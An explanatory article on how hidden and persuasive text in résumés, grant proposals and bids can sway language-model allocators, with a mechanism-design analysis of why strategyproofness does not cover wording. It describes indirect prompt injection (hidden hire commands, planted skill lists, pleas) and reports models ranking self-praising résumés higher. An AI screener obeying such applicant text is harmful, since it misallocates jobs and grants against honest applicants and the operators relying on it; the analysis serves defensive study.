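# How persuasive and hidden text in applications can manipulate language models that allocate jobs, grants and contracts

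## What a language-model allocator is and how applicants' text can sway it

An allocator is a system that decides who receives a scarce good, such as a job interview, a research grant or a supply contract, or ranks the candidates so that a person can decide. In a language-model allocator, a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude) reads the applications, which are free text such as résumés, proposals, bids or letters asking for help. Older screening software mostly matched keywords, but a language model responds to whole sentences, so any sentence in an application can in principle change the result, even one that gives no information about the candidate.

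Human assessors have always known that candidates write their own applications. When software does the assessing, Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield*, a proposed defence for résumé screening, a candidate can steer the outcome if the model treats part of the document as an instruction instead of as material to judge. For example, a model may obey a line in a résumé ordering it to hire the candidate, which a human recruiter would dismiss.

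### Current use in hiring, grants and procurement

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely. SHRM, the American professional body for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their organisations used AI in HR, and 27% reported using it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used it somewhere in HR. Résumé parsing was one of the common uses, and a March summary by SHRM (2026) also lists résumé screening and candidate matching. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a poll by Resume Genius, a résumé-writing service, in which 79% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring or recruiting.

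The gap is probably due largely to how the questions were worded. "Somewhere in hiring" includes using a chatbot to draft job advertisements, and neither survey isolates language models that score or rank applications. Bramwell adds that the tools mainly handle administrative and early-stage work and do not replace human decisions. That is hard to reconcile with WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), which relays an unnamed national survey in which 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human sees them. The 65% figure deserves little weight without the survey's name or wording. AI is clearly common in recruiting, but it is unclear how many employers reject candidates on a model's score alone.

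Research funders have moved more cautiously. Among the documented cases, the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has gone furthest. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) presents its pilot. Science|Business reports that a specially trained model screened out about one in six applications to one biomedical call, and two human reviewers checked whether each rejection was fair. Other funders give the software a smaller role. The Swiss National Science Foundation, included in the handbook *Funding by Algorithm*, uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers, who still make the judgment themselves.

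Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. This gives UKRI a pressing reason to automate, but the measures it is introducing from October 2026 include AI assessment only as a retrospective trial, which will compare a model's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. Human judgement stays central to live funding decisions.

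In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health announced that applications substantially developed by AI would be ineligible for funding. Two critics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* call this rule impossible to enforce. They want funders to use AI more, to assess applicants' track records, and to rely less on the written proposal. Granted AI's *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal* describes a federal health agency letting language models read proposals in one programme, but this is a vendor's blog and weak evidence on its own.

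Dated figures on how many procurement buyers let a language model score bids are hard to find. The employer surveys and funders' announcements don't cover this, and most of the evidence on supplier selection comes from experiments.

### One résumé from upload to shortlist

Suppose an applicant for an IT support post uploads a PDF. Software first extracts the characters stored in the file, which may include words that a person looking at the page cannot see. The applicant can begin to influence the model here by putting text in the file that the page does not show. However, some applicant-tracking systems strip out formatting, which can expose hidden text to reviewers, according to *AI Prompt Injections*, a July 2026 note by the American law firm Mintz.

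The system then sorts the text into fields such as skills, experience and education. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who worked with the recruiting-software company hireEZ, describe this step as typical in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They add that systems often check keywords against the job's requirements before assessing applications more closely. A list of software tools planted in the file goes into the skills field and counts. The researchers hypothesise that a bare command to hire the applicant probably drops out because it fits no field, and that this is why applicants favour planted skills over commands. They did not test attacks on working systems.

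Next the language model scores the application or ranks it against others. It receives the job description, the employer's instructions and the applicant's material, either sorted into fields or as raw text. Barach notes that in the simplest pipelines the résumé text follows the instructions with no separator. Wording can influence the result most at this step, because commands, praise and false claims all reach the model together. Sorting the material into fields reduces this influence but does not eliminate it, since a description of past work is still prose.

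Only applicants ranked above a cut-off then go forward, for example the top twenty. Applicants cannot change the cut-off through what they write, but a small rise in rank can matter if they are close to it. Gaining five places would put the candidate ranked twenty-second through, but not the one ranked fortieth. In experiments on synthetic résumés, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, found that added self-promotion could occasionally move a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one. They locate the risk near such cut-offs.

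Finally, a recruiter reads the remaining résumés. Visible praise and falsehoods can sway her too, but hidden text can affect her only through the ranking she sees. Even if she checks the shortlist carefully, she may never see the candidate whom a manipulated résumé pushed off it.

Grant review follows the same outline, but with different emphasis. A proposal is a long argument, and the quality of that argument is part of what the funder wants to judge, so sorting it into fields would lose much of the evidence of its merit. Human checks can also come at a different point. At "la Caixa", reviewers check the model's rejections, which protects good proposals written in dull prose. This check doesn't catch a weak proposal whose persuasive writing got it past the model, but that proposal still goes through ordinary peer review.

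In supplier selection, the decision can depend largely on price and technical requirements, which a buyer can compare without interpreting prose. The supplier's wording matters more in method statements, quality claims and product descriptions. Often only a few suppliers bid, and a small shift in judgement between two of them can decide who wins the contract.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from applications

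Prompt injection is text that someone places in the material a model processes, to change how the model does its task. Researchers call it indirect when the writer, like an applicant, has no direct access to the system and relies on it to pick up the text.

The weakness comes from how the model takes in text, which *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes formally. The model's input, x = s‖u, is the operator's trusted instructions s followed by the outsider's text u. A single function E turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and the model f maps the sequence of lists to probabilities over what to do next, such as which word to produce. Each token in x comes from a trusted or an untrusted source, but f does not receive the source as an input. The word "recommend" gets the same numbers from E whether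 the employer or the applicant typed it. The model can infer who probably wrote it from its position and surroundings, but that inference can be wrong.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. David C compares it with prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by guaranteeing that the database engine never treats the form's contents as a command. Nothing in a language model could support such a guarantee, because the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore suspects that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection.

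Operators can label the parts of a prompt, for instance by putting markers around the résumé and warning the model that everything inside is data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built probes to measure who a model internally treats as the speaker, and found that the model relies more on how a passage sounds than on its label. Before the model had produced any tokens, the degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. Barach is more hopeful about labelled blocks, but he tested them on a simulated screener, so it is unclear how well a real model would follow the label.

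"Not reliably" covers a wide range, and the best models of 2026 do far better than others. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) passes on results for a general test of indirect injection, run by the security firm Gray Swan according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*:

| Model (2026) | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Within fifteen attempts |
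|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product and a competitor's, and the test did not involve résumés. An applicant usually submits once and cannot see how the system responds, so the single-attempt column is the closer comparison. More importantly, an allocator needs to do more than resist injected commands, because a screener can follow its instructions and still accept a false list of skills as true.

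### Kinds of manipulative text

In instruction injection, an applicant tells the model what to decide. In a mild case, the applicant adds a line asking the screening software to put them forward for interview.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "data injection" for concealed professional content meant to influence keyword matching and scoring, such as a list of programming tools or requirements copied from the job advertisement. This content includes no instructions and may even be true. They detected hidden injections in roughly 1% of real résumés, and data injection was by far the more common kind.

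Persuasive text praises the applicant, claims authority or presses for speed without adding any fact that anyone could check. For example, a grant applicant might write that the field will regret any delay in funding the work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks on its systems increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people through plausible stories) more than blunt commands. It compares an AI agent to a customer-service agent who can grant refunds and must expect some customers to mislead or threaten.

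The last kind is false factual claims. An applicant might claim ten years of experience instead of five, or, in OpenAI's setting, a customer might falsely say that a refund never arrived. Barach excludes visible false claims from his study because he considers them a problem of truthfulness, not injection. This distinction makes sense for a security engineer, since the remedy for false claims is to check references, but it matters less to an employer, who ends up with the wrong hire either way.

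Any of these kinds of text can be visible, or hidden so that software extracts it but a human reader does not see it. If a model receives only the extracted text, its input does not show which parts were hidden. Hiding the text therefore serves to keep the recruiter from noticing it. It also leaves evidence of intent, because few honest applicants have a reason to hide their skills from a recruiter.

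Visible text offers no such clue, so manipulation is harder to tell from ordinary self-promotion. Baxi and colleagues define prompt injection to include any self-promotional text that adds no qualifications and aims to influence the model. One of the two texts they tested only calls the candidate exceptionally well qualified, as honest applicants often do in cover letters. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model of 2025, ranked résumés much higher when they included this text, while the rankings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024, barely changed. Zhang and colleagues looked only for hidden content, so the same sentence in ordinary type would fall outside their study. Mintz, summarising that study's results, treats data injection as separate from prompt injection. One study's rate of "prompt injection" can therefore include conduct that another study would not count.

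Barach's detector looks for passages that address the evaluator instead of describing the candidate. This is a workable test for commands, but it misses praise. Checking whether the text adds anything verifiable would catch the praise, but it would also flag much of what career advisers recommend.

### Allocation rules and truthful preferences

Economists have a long-standing theory of how to stop people from gaming an allocation rule, which is a procedure that takes participants' reports and determines who gets what. Unlike the text of an application, the reports in this theory are usually preferences, given as rankings of the possible outcomes or the value a person places on each. A preference misreport is a false ranking or valuation that someone submits to get a better outcome.

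A language model can serve as such a rule. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) asked open models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to choose public projects within a budget. In one version, the models received voters' preferences as ordinary sentences instead of numbers. Another model had written those sentences from recorded votes, so no voter was trying to persuade anyone.

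A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. Write θ for participant i's true preferences, θ′ for any false report, r for the reports of everyone else, f for the rule, and u for the value that i, judging by θ, places on the result. The rule is strategyproof when

u(f(θ, r)) ≥ u(f(θ′, r))

for every participant and every possible θ, θ′ and r.

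In the simplest example, people choose in a fixed order. Three trainees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, submit rankings of three posts: North, South and West. Ana gets her top choice, Ben gets the highest post on his list that is still free, and Chloe gets what remains. Ben truly prefers North, then South, then West. If Ana takes North, an honest ranking gets him South, the best post left. Moving South to the top of his list would still get him South, but if Ana had taken West, he would miss out on North. Moving West above South would get him West, which he likes least. Ben's ranking can't affect what Ana takes, and an honest ranking already gets him the best post left, so a false one can't get him a better post and may get him a worse one.

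The argument holds when nothing Ben writes can change the order. If a language model sets the order by reading the trainees' letters, a more persuasive letter can move Ben ahead of Ana even if he submits only truthful rankings.

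## Why guarantees of truthful preference reporting do not cover the wording of an application

Ben's letter changes his place in the queue even though he ranks the posts honestly. The definition of a strategyproof rule does not include the letter, so a strategyproof rule can still reward a persuasive one. Writing the rule and the language model as two separate functions shows where the guarantee stops applying.

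### From preference reports to whole documents

An allocation rule f takes one preference report from each participant and returns an outcome. It is strategyproof if no participant can ever get a better outcome by reporting falsely than by reporting honestly. A language-model allocator g instead takes one document from each applicant and returns an outcome or, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, a probability for each outcome. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the mathematics of such rules, defines a mechanism as a set of permitted messages and a function from messages to outcomes. Both f and g are mechanisms under this definition, but f permits only preference reports, while g permits any text that fits in the document.

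Split a document d into three parts, (p, q, w). The first, p, is the preferences it states, and q is the facts it states. Everything else goes into w: the tone, the order of the paragraphs, praise, appeals, and any commands to the software, hidden or visible. The property that matters here has no settled name, so call it content invariance. An allocator is content-invariant if

g((p, q, w), e) = g((p, q, w′), e)

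for every p and q, every pair of wordings w and w′, and every set e of documents from the other applicants. When g is random, the equation means equal probabilities. A model that scores the same file 71 on Monday and 69 on Tuesday may still be content-invariant. If rewording the file raises its chances, the model is not.

Strategyproofness concerns only preference reports, but an applicant chooses a whole document, of which p is one part. If content invariance fails, some pair of documents states the same preferences and facts but gives the applicant different chances of winning, and an applicant who wants the prize will submit the one with the better chance. Yet if everyone's facts and wording are held fixed and only the stated preferences vary, g reduces to an ordinary rule f, which may still be strategyproof, as it is for the three trainees once their letters have determined the order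 in which they choose.

A content-invariant rule, which ignores the wording of applications, can still reward applicants for misreporting their preferences. Suppose a training office uses such a rule. It gives each post to someone who ranked it first, settles ties in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe, and then hands out whatever is left. Ana and Ben both rank North first, and Chloe ranks South first. Ana gets North, Chloe gets South, and Ben gets West, his last choice. If Ben had falsely ranked South first, he would have got it instead of Chloe. An organisation that wants protection against both kinds of manipulation has to guard against each one separately.

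Instruction injection and persuasive text change only w, so any gain from them is a failure of content invariance. In data injection, a hidden list that repeats skills already on the page also changes only w, but a list that adds new skills changes q, and it then matters whether the applicant has them. False claims also change q, so content invariance doesn't protect against them and an employer has to check them.

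Not every organisation should want complete invariance to wording. A company hiring a press officer learns something from how well the cover letter reads, and a research funder wants to know whether the argument in a proposal is coherent. In such cases it makes sense to count the quality of the writing among the facts, q, and to ask for invariance only to the rest of the wording. Which aspects of the writing to count is a judgement about the job or the grant, and the formalism doesn't determine it.

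Sometimes a single system performs the two functions in sequence. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for university courses. A student writes a paragraph about the timetable she would like, a language model reads it and answers questions about which of two timetables she would prefer, and a separate procedure uses the answers to assign courses. In simulations where Llama 3.1 8B (2024) wrote the paragraphs in the role of students, one paragraph raised the value of a student's timetable by 19.3% compared with filling in only the usual form.

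Any guarantee about the assignment procedure applies only to the answers the procedure receives, so it covers the student only if the language model translates her paragraph into those answers faithfully. In course allocation, she has good reason to write honestly, because the model uses her paragraph to identify the courses she wants. The simulation also gave every course unlimited places, so no student could gain at another's expense. Applicants lack these reasons to be honest when a model uses their paragraphs to judge how deserving they are and only one of them can win.

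### One grant and three applicants

Suppose a charity has one grant to give and three applicants who all want it, Dev, Elena and Farid. The charity has checked their circumstances and given them need scores of 70, 68 and 60, and it intends to give the grant to the applicant with the highest need score. A language model reads the applications and produces the final scores. Elena adds a paragraph to hers about how much the charity would regret turning her away. Nothing in the paragraph can be checked, but the model gives her 3 extra points for it.

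| Applicant | Verified need | Final score if only Elena pleads | Final score if all plead with equal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 70 | 70 | 73 |
| Elena | 68 | 71 | 71 |
| Farid | 60 | 60 | 63 |

Elena wins with 71. She hasn't misreported her preferences, because she does want the grant, or any facts, because the charity verified her need and she never disputed the figure. Whether the effect changes the outcome depends on the gap between the scores. Three points are enough to overcome Dev's lead of two, but Farid would need more than ten.

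The last column shows that if all three plead and the model rewards each plea equally, Dev wins again and the only loss is the time they spent writing. The wrong person wins when some pleas work better than others, either because some applicants write better ones or because the model responds more to some than to others.

With a random allocator, the plea changes the odds. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, Elena beats Dev about 24% of the time without the plea and about 64% of the time with it. The charity could not detect this from any single decision, because Elena sometimes wins without the plea too.

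The charity's rule, which gives the grant to the neediest applicant among those who say they want it, is strategyproof. The only preference an applicant could misreport is wanting the grant, and saying she doesn't want it would lose it for her. But a rule that gives the grant to whoever writes the longest letter, or to whoever is tallest, is strategyproof for the same reason. The theory developed around problems such as voting, where the organiser doesn't know what people want. A charity already knows that its applicants want money. The private information that matters is their need, and a guarantee about preferences can't give the charity reliable knowledge of that.

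### The revelation principle

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, already allows for messages of any kind, including documents. It handles them with the revelation principle, which Novikov dates to 1973–1979. The principle concerns equilibrium, a state in which each participant's strategy is the best reply to everyone else's. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (2012) explains that if a complicated and interactive procedure produces some outcome in equilibrium, a simple procedure in which participants just report their types can produce the same outcome. A participant's "type" is their private information, and reporting it truthfully is each participant's best choice under the simple procedure.

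The proof takes one step. Let σᵢ(θᵢ) be the document that applicant i submits in equilibrium if her type is θᵢ. Define a new rule

f*(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(σ₁(θ₁), …, σₙ(θₙ))

Under f*, each applicant states her type, the procedure writes the document she would have written herself, and the old allocator g decides. If Elena lied about her type, the procedure would submit a document that she could have submitted under g but chose not to, so she gains nothing by lying.

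In the grant example, suppose pleading takes no effort and all three applicants do it. The model gives Elena's plea 3 points because her project concerns sick children, and gives nothing for Dev's drainage project or Farid's sports hall. Elena wins with 71 points, against 70 and 60 for the other two. Under f*, the three state their circumstances plainly and the procedure in effect writes each one's best plea for them. Elena wins again, so the applicant with the greatest verified need still loses even though everyone has told the truth.

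So the principle reproduces the outcome of g, including its errors. The rule f* is content-invariant because it leaves applicants no wording to choose, but it has the plea's effect built in. The existence of such a truthful rule is therefore no evidence in favour of the allocator the charity actually runs, where applicants do choose the wording.

The truthful version may also need powers that the organisation doesn't have. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses approval decisions in which agents inflate their reports in equilibrium. A truthful mechanism with the same outcome exists, but it has to charge the agent whenever it grants approval. The original procedure has no way to do this, and few charities could charge the winner of a grant. Without the charge, the only procedures that elicit honest reports are those that ignore them.

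The same paper contains a reason to tolerate inflation. In its model, under a feasibility condition, the procedure with inflated reports produces as much welfare as any mechanism that could levy the charge. A principal who knows how much everyone inflates can adjust the bar to match. This is harder to know when applicants inflate through prose, because the effect on a language model varies with the model and the passage. The principle also assumes an equilibrium, but most applicants never see their scores, so they have little chance of working out their best reply.

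### Gibbard's theorem and arbitrary strategies

Another classical result, a theorem in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), seems to cover documents directly. The theorem is about game forms, which are games with no values yet attached to the outcomes. A player's strategy in a game form can be any action, including submitting an essay.

Gibbard's theorem concerns dominant strategies. *Allan Gibbard*, Vlek's lecture slides on the paper, defines a strategy as dominant for a player if, whatever the others do, it serves her goals at least as well as any alternative would. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every preference ordering she might have. Gibbard proved that a game form without chance is straightforward only if one player dictates the result or fewer than three outcomes are possible.

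The proof uses the same substitution as the revelation principle. If a game form g is straightforward, each player k has a dominant strategy σₖ(P) for every preference ordering P. Substituting these strategies into g gives a voting scheme, v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)), in which people state their preferences and never gain by misstating them. With three or more outcomes, such a scheme must be a dictatorship, so g must be one too.

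Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, state the conditions on the voting version. The rule must pick a single outcome, at least three outcomes must be possible, and preferences must be unrestricted, meaning that a participant may rank the outcomes in any order. The grant meets the first two conditions but not the third. Dev wants to win, and he doesn't care whether Elena or Farid gets the money if he loses. No applicant here would most like a rival to win, though Gibbard's setting allows for that. When preferences are this restricted, it is easy to find rules that are neither dictatorial nor open to preference misreports, and the charity's rule is one of them.

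A more important limit is that the theorem does not separate honest actions from dishonest ones, even where it applies. Suppose again that a plea is free and never lowers a score. Then pleading as effectively as possible is a dominant strategy for anyone who wants the grant. Everyone has a dominant strategy on this narrow range of preferences, and the grant can still go to Elena. A game form specifies actions and outcomes, but not which actions are honest or which carry information about need. The theorem can therefore establish whether applicants need to guess what others will do, but not whether the winning application is an accurate description or a sob story.

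Randomness doesn't change this. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) extended the analysis to game forms in which each combination of strategies leads to a lottery over outcomes, as happens when a language model samples its answers. He distinguished unilateral forms, in which only one player can influence the outcome, from duple forms, in which only two fixed outcomes are possible. For voting with an element of chance, he proved that any strategyproof scheme is a random mixture of these two kinds. The analysis still concerns what players can achieve given arbitrary preferences, and it doesn't treat persuasion separately.

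### Cheap talk and the rational reader

Pleas in an application may not matter, because a sensible reader ignores them. Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send and nobody can verify it. In the standard model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, an informed sender writes to a receiver, who then acts, and the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium the sender reveals only roughly what he knows. The message becomes less precise as their interests diverge, until it carries no information.

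The reasoning is even simpler in the grant case, because every applicant wants the same thing, however needy she is. If a plea raised the reader's estimate of an applicant's need, every applicant would include it. The plea would then no longer distinguish needy applicants from comfortable ones, and a rational reader would return to the estimate she had before reading it.

This argument about equilibrium is sound, but its weak point is the assumption that the reader knows what applicants of every type are likely to write and revises her beliefs accordingly. A language model responds as its training has shaped it to. It may have learned from human writing that earnest appeals tend to accompany real need, which could be true of that writing but false of applications to this charity. A recruiter who has read two hundred letters from applicants calling themselves exceptional will probably stop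 noticing the word, but a model that scores each letter separately treats the two-hundredth as it treated the first, unless its operator intervenes.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one language model, the sender, argue about controversial claims to another, the receiver, and measured how far the receiver's stance moved. The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Training was lopsided, because the receiver stayed fixed while the sender learned by trial and error which messages worked. Even a sender with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 3B, became significantly more persuasive, and its gains carried over to other receivers.

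The receiver may still have been rational. A rational reader also changes her mind when someone selectively discloses favourable information, as the theory Cheng and You used predicts. The 45 people they asked to judge 149 transcripts found the receiver's changes of stance mostly reasonable in direction and size. The experiment also dealt with opinions, and nothing scarce was at stake. But it does show how a writer can adapt to a reader who cannot adapt back, whereas the cheap-talk argument depends on both adapting.

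A reader who ignored all cheap talk would be content-invariant with respect to it, so the objection that a rational reader would ignore it assumes the property in question. Whether a given model has this property must be tested. DeepSeek-V3.2 evidently did not, since it ranked résumés higher when they included a claim that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified.

### Quality as part of the report

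So far a report has mostly meant a report of preferences, but the theory also covers false claims about quality, because an applicant's type can include need, skill or experience. If Elena's true need is 68 and she claims 75, she has misreported her type, and a rule that makes truthful reporting of types optimal would protect against the lie.

When everyone wants the prize, however, a rule that makes honesty optimal for every applicant without checks, payments or penalties must ignore what applicants claim about themselves. Let h(q, r) be the probability that an applicant who claims quality q wins when the others report r. An applicant whose true quality is q will report it honestly only if h(q, r) ≥ h(q′, r) for every other claim q′. An applicant whose true quality is q′ will report that honestly only if h(q′, r) ≥ h(q, r). Both conditions hold only if the two probabilities are equal, so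 an applicant's claim cannot affect their chance of winning. The charity could draw lots, or it could start checking claims.

Checking every fact, as the charity did for Dev, Elena and Farid, leaves the wording unchecked. Elena's plea contains no claim about her need, so there is no false report to catch. Stretching the idea of a type further to include her persuasiveness would satisfy the mathematics. But an honest report would then state how persuasive she is, and a truthful rule that reproduced the outcomes of g would reward her for it, even though the charity set out to reward need.

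A more promising idea is to keep persuasive passages out of the evidence used for the decision. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes something similar for paid advice, where a client wants an adviser's report to influence the decision but doesn't want the adviser to influence how the client later grades the advice. A first step converts each report into a record of claims, cited passages and assumptions. People can still read unsupported persuasive language, but it doesn't automatically become official evidence.

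Della Penna then proves that honest advice remains the best policy if

γ > D + 2Lε

γ is what the adviser gains by being honest when he can't influence the grading, and D is his own stake in the client's decision. ε measures how far his report can shift his own grade, and L measures how sensitive his pay is to that grade. A grant applicant is unlikely to satisfy this inequality. The decision determines whether the applicant gets the grant, so D is large, and nobody pays applicants afterwards for having described themselves accurately, so γ is usually zero. A charity can use the same kind of record, but the guarantee would not apply. Converting prose into a record also involves reading the applicant's text, so the record may itself depend on the wording.

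### When the checks catch only some lies

Real checks verify applications only partly. A referee might let an applicant with two years of experience claim three, but not ten. The revelation principle can then fail, because its proof assumes that an applicant can send any document that another type of applicant could send. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied settings where the messages available to an agent depend on the agent's true type, and worked out when the principle still holds.

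Their counterexample has three types and two outcomes, and Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, sets it out in full. All three types prefer the same outcome, so it translates easily into a grant, assuming for the moment that the charity can fund everyone who qualifies:

| True level of need | Claims that pass the checks | Result the charity wants |
|---|---|---|
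| Low | low, middle | no grant |
| Middle | middle, high | grant |
| High | high | grant |

A truthful rule would have to fund anyone who claims middle need, because honest middle applicants make that claim. Low applicants can and will make it too, so no truthful rule gives the charity what it wants. The charity can get that result with a rule that relies on exaggeration, by funding only those who claim high need. High applicants qualify honestly, middle applicants qualify by exaggerating one step, and low applicants can't exaggerate that far. Middle applicants who are too scrupulous to exaggerate get nothing.

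Green and Laffont showed that the revelation principle still holds if the permitted claims are nested, meaning that if a weak applicant can pass as average and an average one can pass as strong, the weak applicant can also pass as strong. Checks that let small exaggerations through but stop large ones break this condition, and most CV checks probably work that way. Singh and Wittman (2001) also suggested, in *Implementation with partial verification*, that the condition may be too restrictive.

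Without the revelation principle, whoever designs the allocator can't limit the search to truthful rules and must also consider rules that invite exaggeration. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rule is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. This is true even when there are only two outcomes and all applicants value them alike, as when everyone wants a grant and the answer is yes or no.

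Strausz repairs this by letting the rule specify both the outcome and the evidence an applicant must present. In the example, applicants first state their true level in an unverified claim. The rule then gives a middle applicant the grant if she presents the evidence of a high one. She can, and a low applicant can't, so everybody's initial claim is honest. The revelation principle holds again, but the exaggeration has only moved from the claim to the evidence the charity demands, much as with the rule that wrote Elena's plea for her.

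Wording fits this framework because the documents people can produce differ from one applicant to the next. Someone who writes poorly in the language of the form can't submit the letter that a fluent rival could. Suppose Elena can write a plea worth 3 points and Dev can't. A rule under which applicants report how well they write and receive a plea drafted to match would not be truthful, because Dev would claim to write well and get a plea he could never have produced.

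### When a better document costs something

An applicant can usually produce a better document by spending time and effort on it or by hiring a consultant. Kephart and Conitzer (2016), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Reporting Costs*, studied this general case, in which an agent of type θ incurs a cost c(θ, θ′) to pass as type θ′. Traditional theory assumes that every such cost is zero. Partial verification is the case where each cost is either zero or infinite.

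Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, a thesis on the same problem, illustrates the failure with a crate of vegetables. Pam knows whether the crate is fresh, decent or rotten. Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten, but can judge only by appearance, which Pam can improve with dyes and scents. A sale is worth 20 to Pam, and disguising the crate costs her:

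| True state | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

If Beth accepts anything that looks decent or better, Pam spends 10 to disguise a rotten crate as decent, sells it for 20 and keeps 10. Beth should instead accept only crates that look fresh. Disguising a rotten crate as fresh would cost Pam 30, more than the sale is worth, so she doesn't try. Disguising a decent crate as fresh costs her only 10, so she does that, sells it and keeps 10. Beth then gets every decision right, but only because Pam disguises her decent crates. Without payments, no truthful rule does as well. If Beth could charge Pam 12 for every crate she accepts, a sale would be worth only 8 to Pam, disguise would never pay, and Beth could safely accept anything that looks decent or better.

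Kephart derives exact conditions for the principle to survive. Where the designer can't adjust payments, as in most grant and hiring decisions, the condition for direct reports of type is that

c(a, b) ≥ c(a, x)

whenever type b can pass as x at any finite cost. Passing as b must cost type a at least as much as passing as x. For the crate, take a as rotten, b as decent and x as fresh. The left side is 10 and the right side is 30, so the condition fails. It fails whenever bigger lies cost more than small ones and the intermediate types can themselves exaggerate.

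*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) seems to contradict this, because it shows that a version of the revelation principle published by Roger Myerson in 1982 does apply to costly misreporting. The disagreement is over what counts as a report. In Kephart's account, any mechanism can become one in which the agent first states her type at no cost and the designer then requests the costly signal she would have sent anyway. The first statement is truthful, so the principle holds in a weak sense. But the designer still has to do the hard part, which is working out which signal to request from each type.

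An applicant with a need score of 68 has no single honest letter, because a terse letter and an eloquent one can both be accurate. A decent crate, by contrast, has an honest appearance, which is how it looks before Pam touches it. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) extends its results to signals that don't correspond directly to types. The designer then has to choose which signal each type should send, and Kephart notes in the thesis that it may not be clear what truthful reporting would mean. A charity could choose a plain statement of facts, but it would still have to make that the applicant's best option, which is difficult if the model gives 3 points for a plea.

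A document that takes effort or money to produce is evidence of whatever made it easier for some applicants to produce than for others. Kephart mentions students who practise admissions-test tricks that have no value outside the test. If strong researchers find it easier than weak ones to write a compelling proposal, the writing is evidence of research ability, and an allocator that disregarded it would lose information. The writing is mainly evidence of money if some proposals are more compelling because their applicants could afford a grant consultant.

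## Economic models in which applicants pay to influence the decision

An applicant who hires a grant consultant or spends a week polishing a letter uses money or effort to influence the decision without becoming a better candidate. Economists have modelled this kind of spending for decades, separately from their work on false preferences. The results usually depend on how much money or effort an applicant needs to look better than she is, and on how much this varies between applicants. Anyone with a chatbot can now write an eloquent plea in seconds, but only some people know which pleas a given allocator rewards.

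### Influence activities in organisations

In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) analysed employees who would find it costly to change jobs and whose contracts don't compensate them for later decisions that affect them, such as promotions. If a manager has discretion over such a decision, employees waste working time trying to influence it. An efficient organisation therefore limits managers' discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect how benefits are distributed among employees but matter little to the organisation as a whole. For example, it can assign offices by seniority, which employees can't change by lobbying their manager.

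The charity's choice between Dev and Elena is a decision of this sort. Their verified need scores are 70 and 68, so the money does nearly as much good with either of them, but each cares a lot about getting it. If all three applicants add a plea worth 3 points, their scores rise to 73, 71 and 63, but the order stays the same and the effort is wasted.

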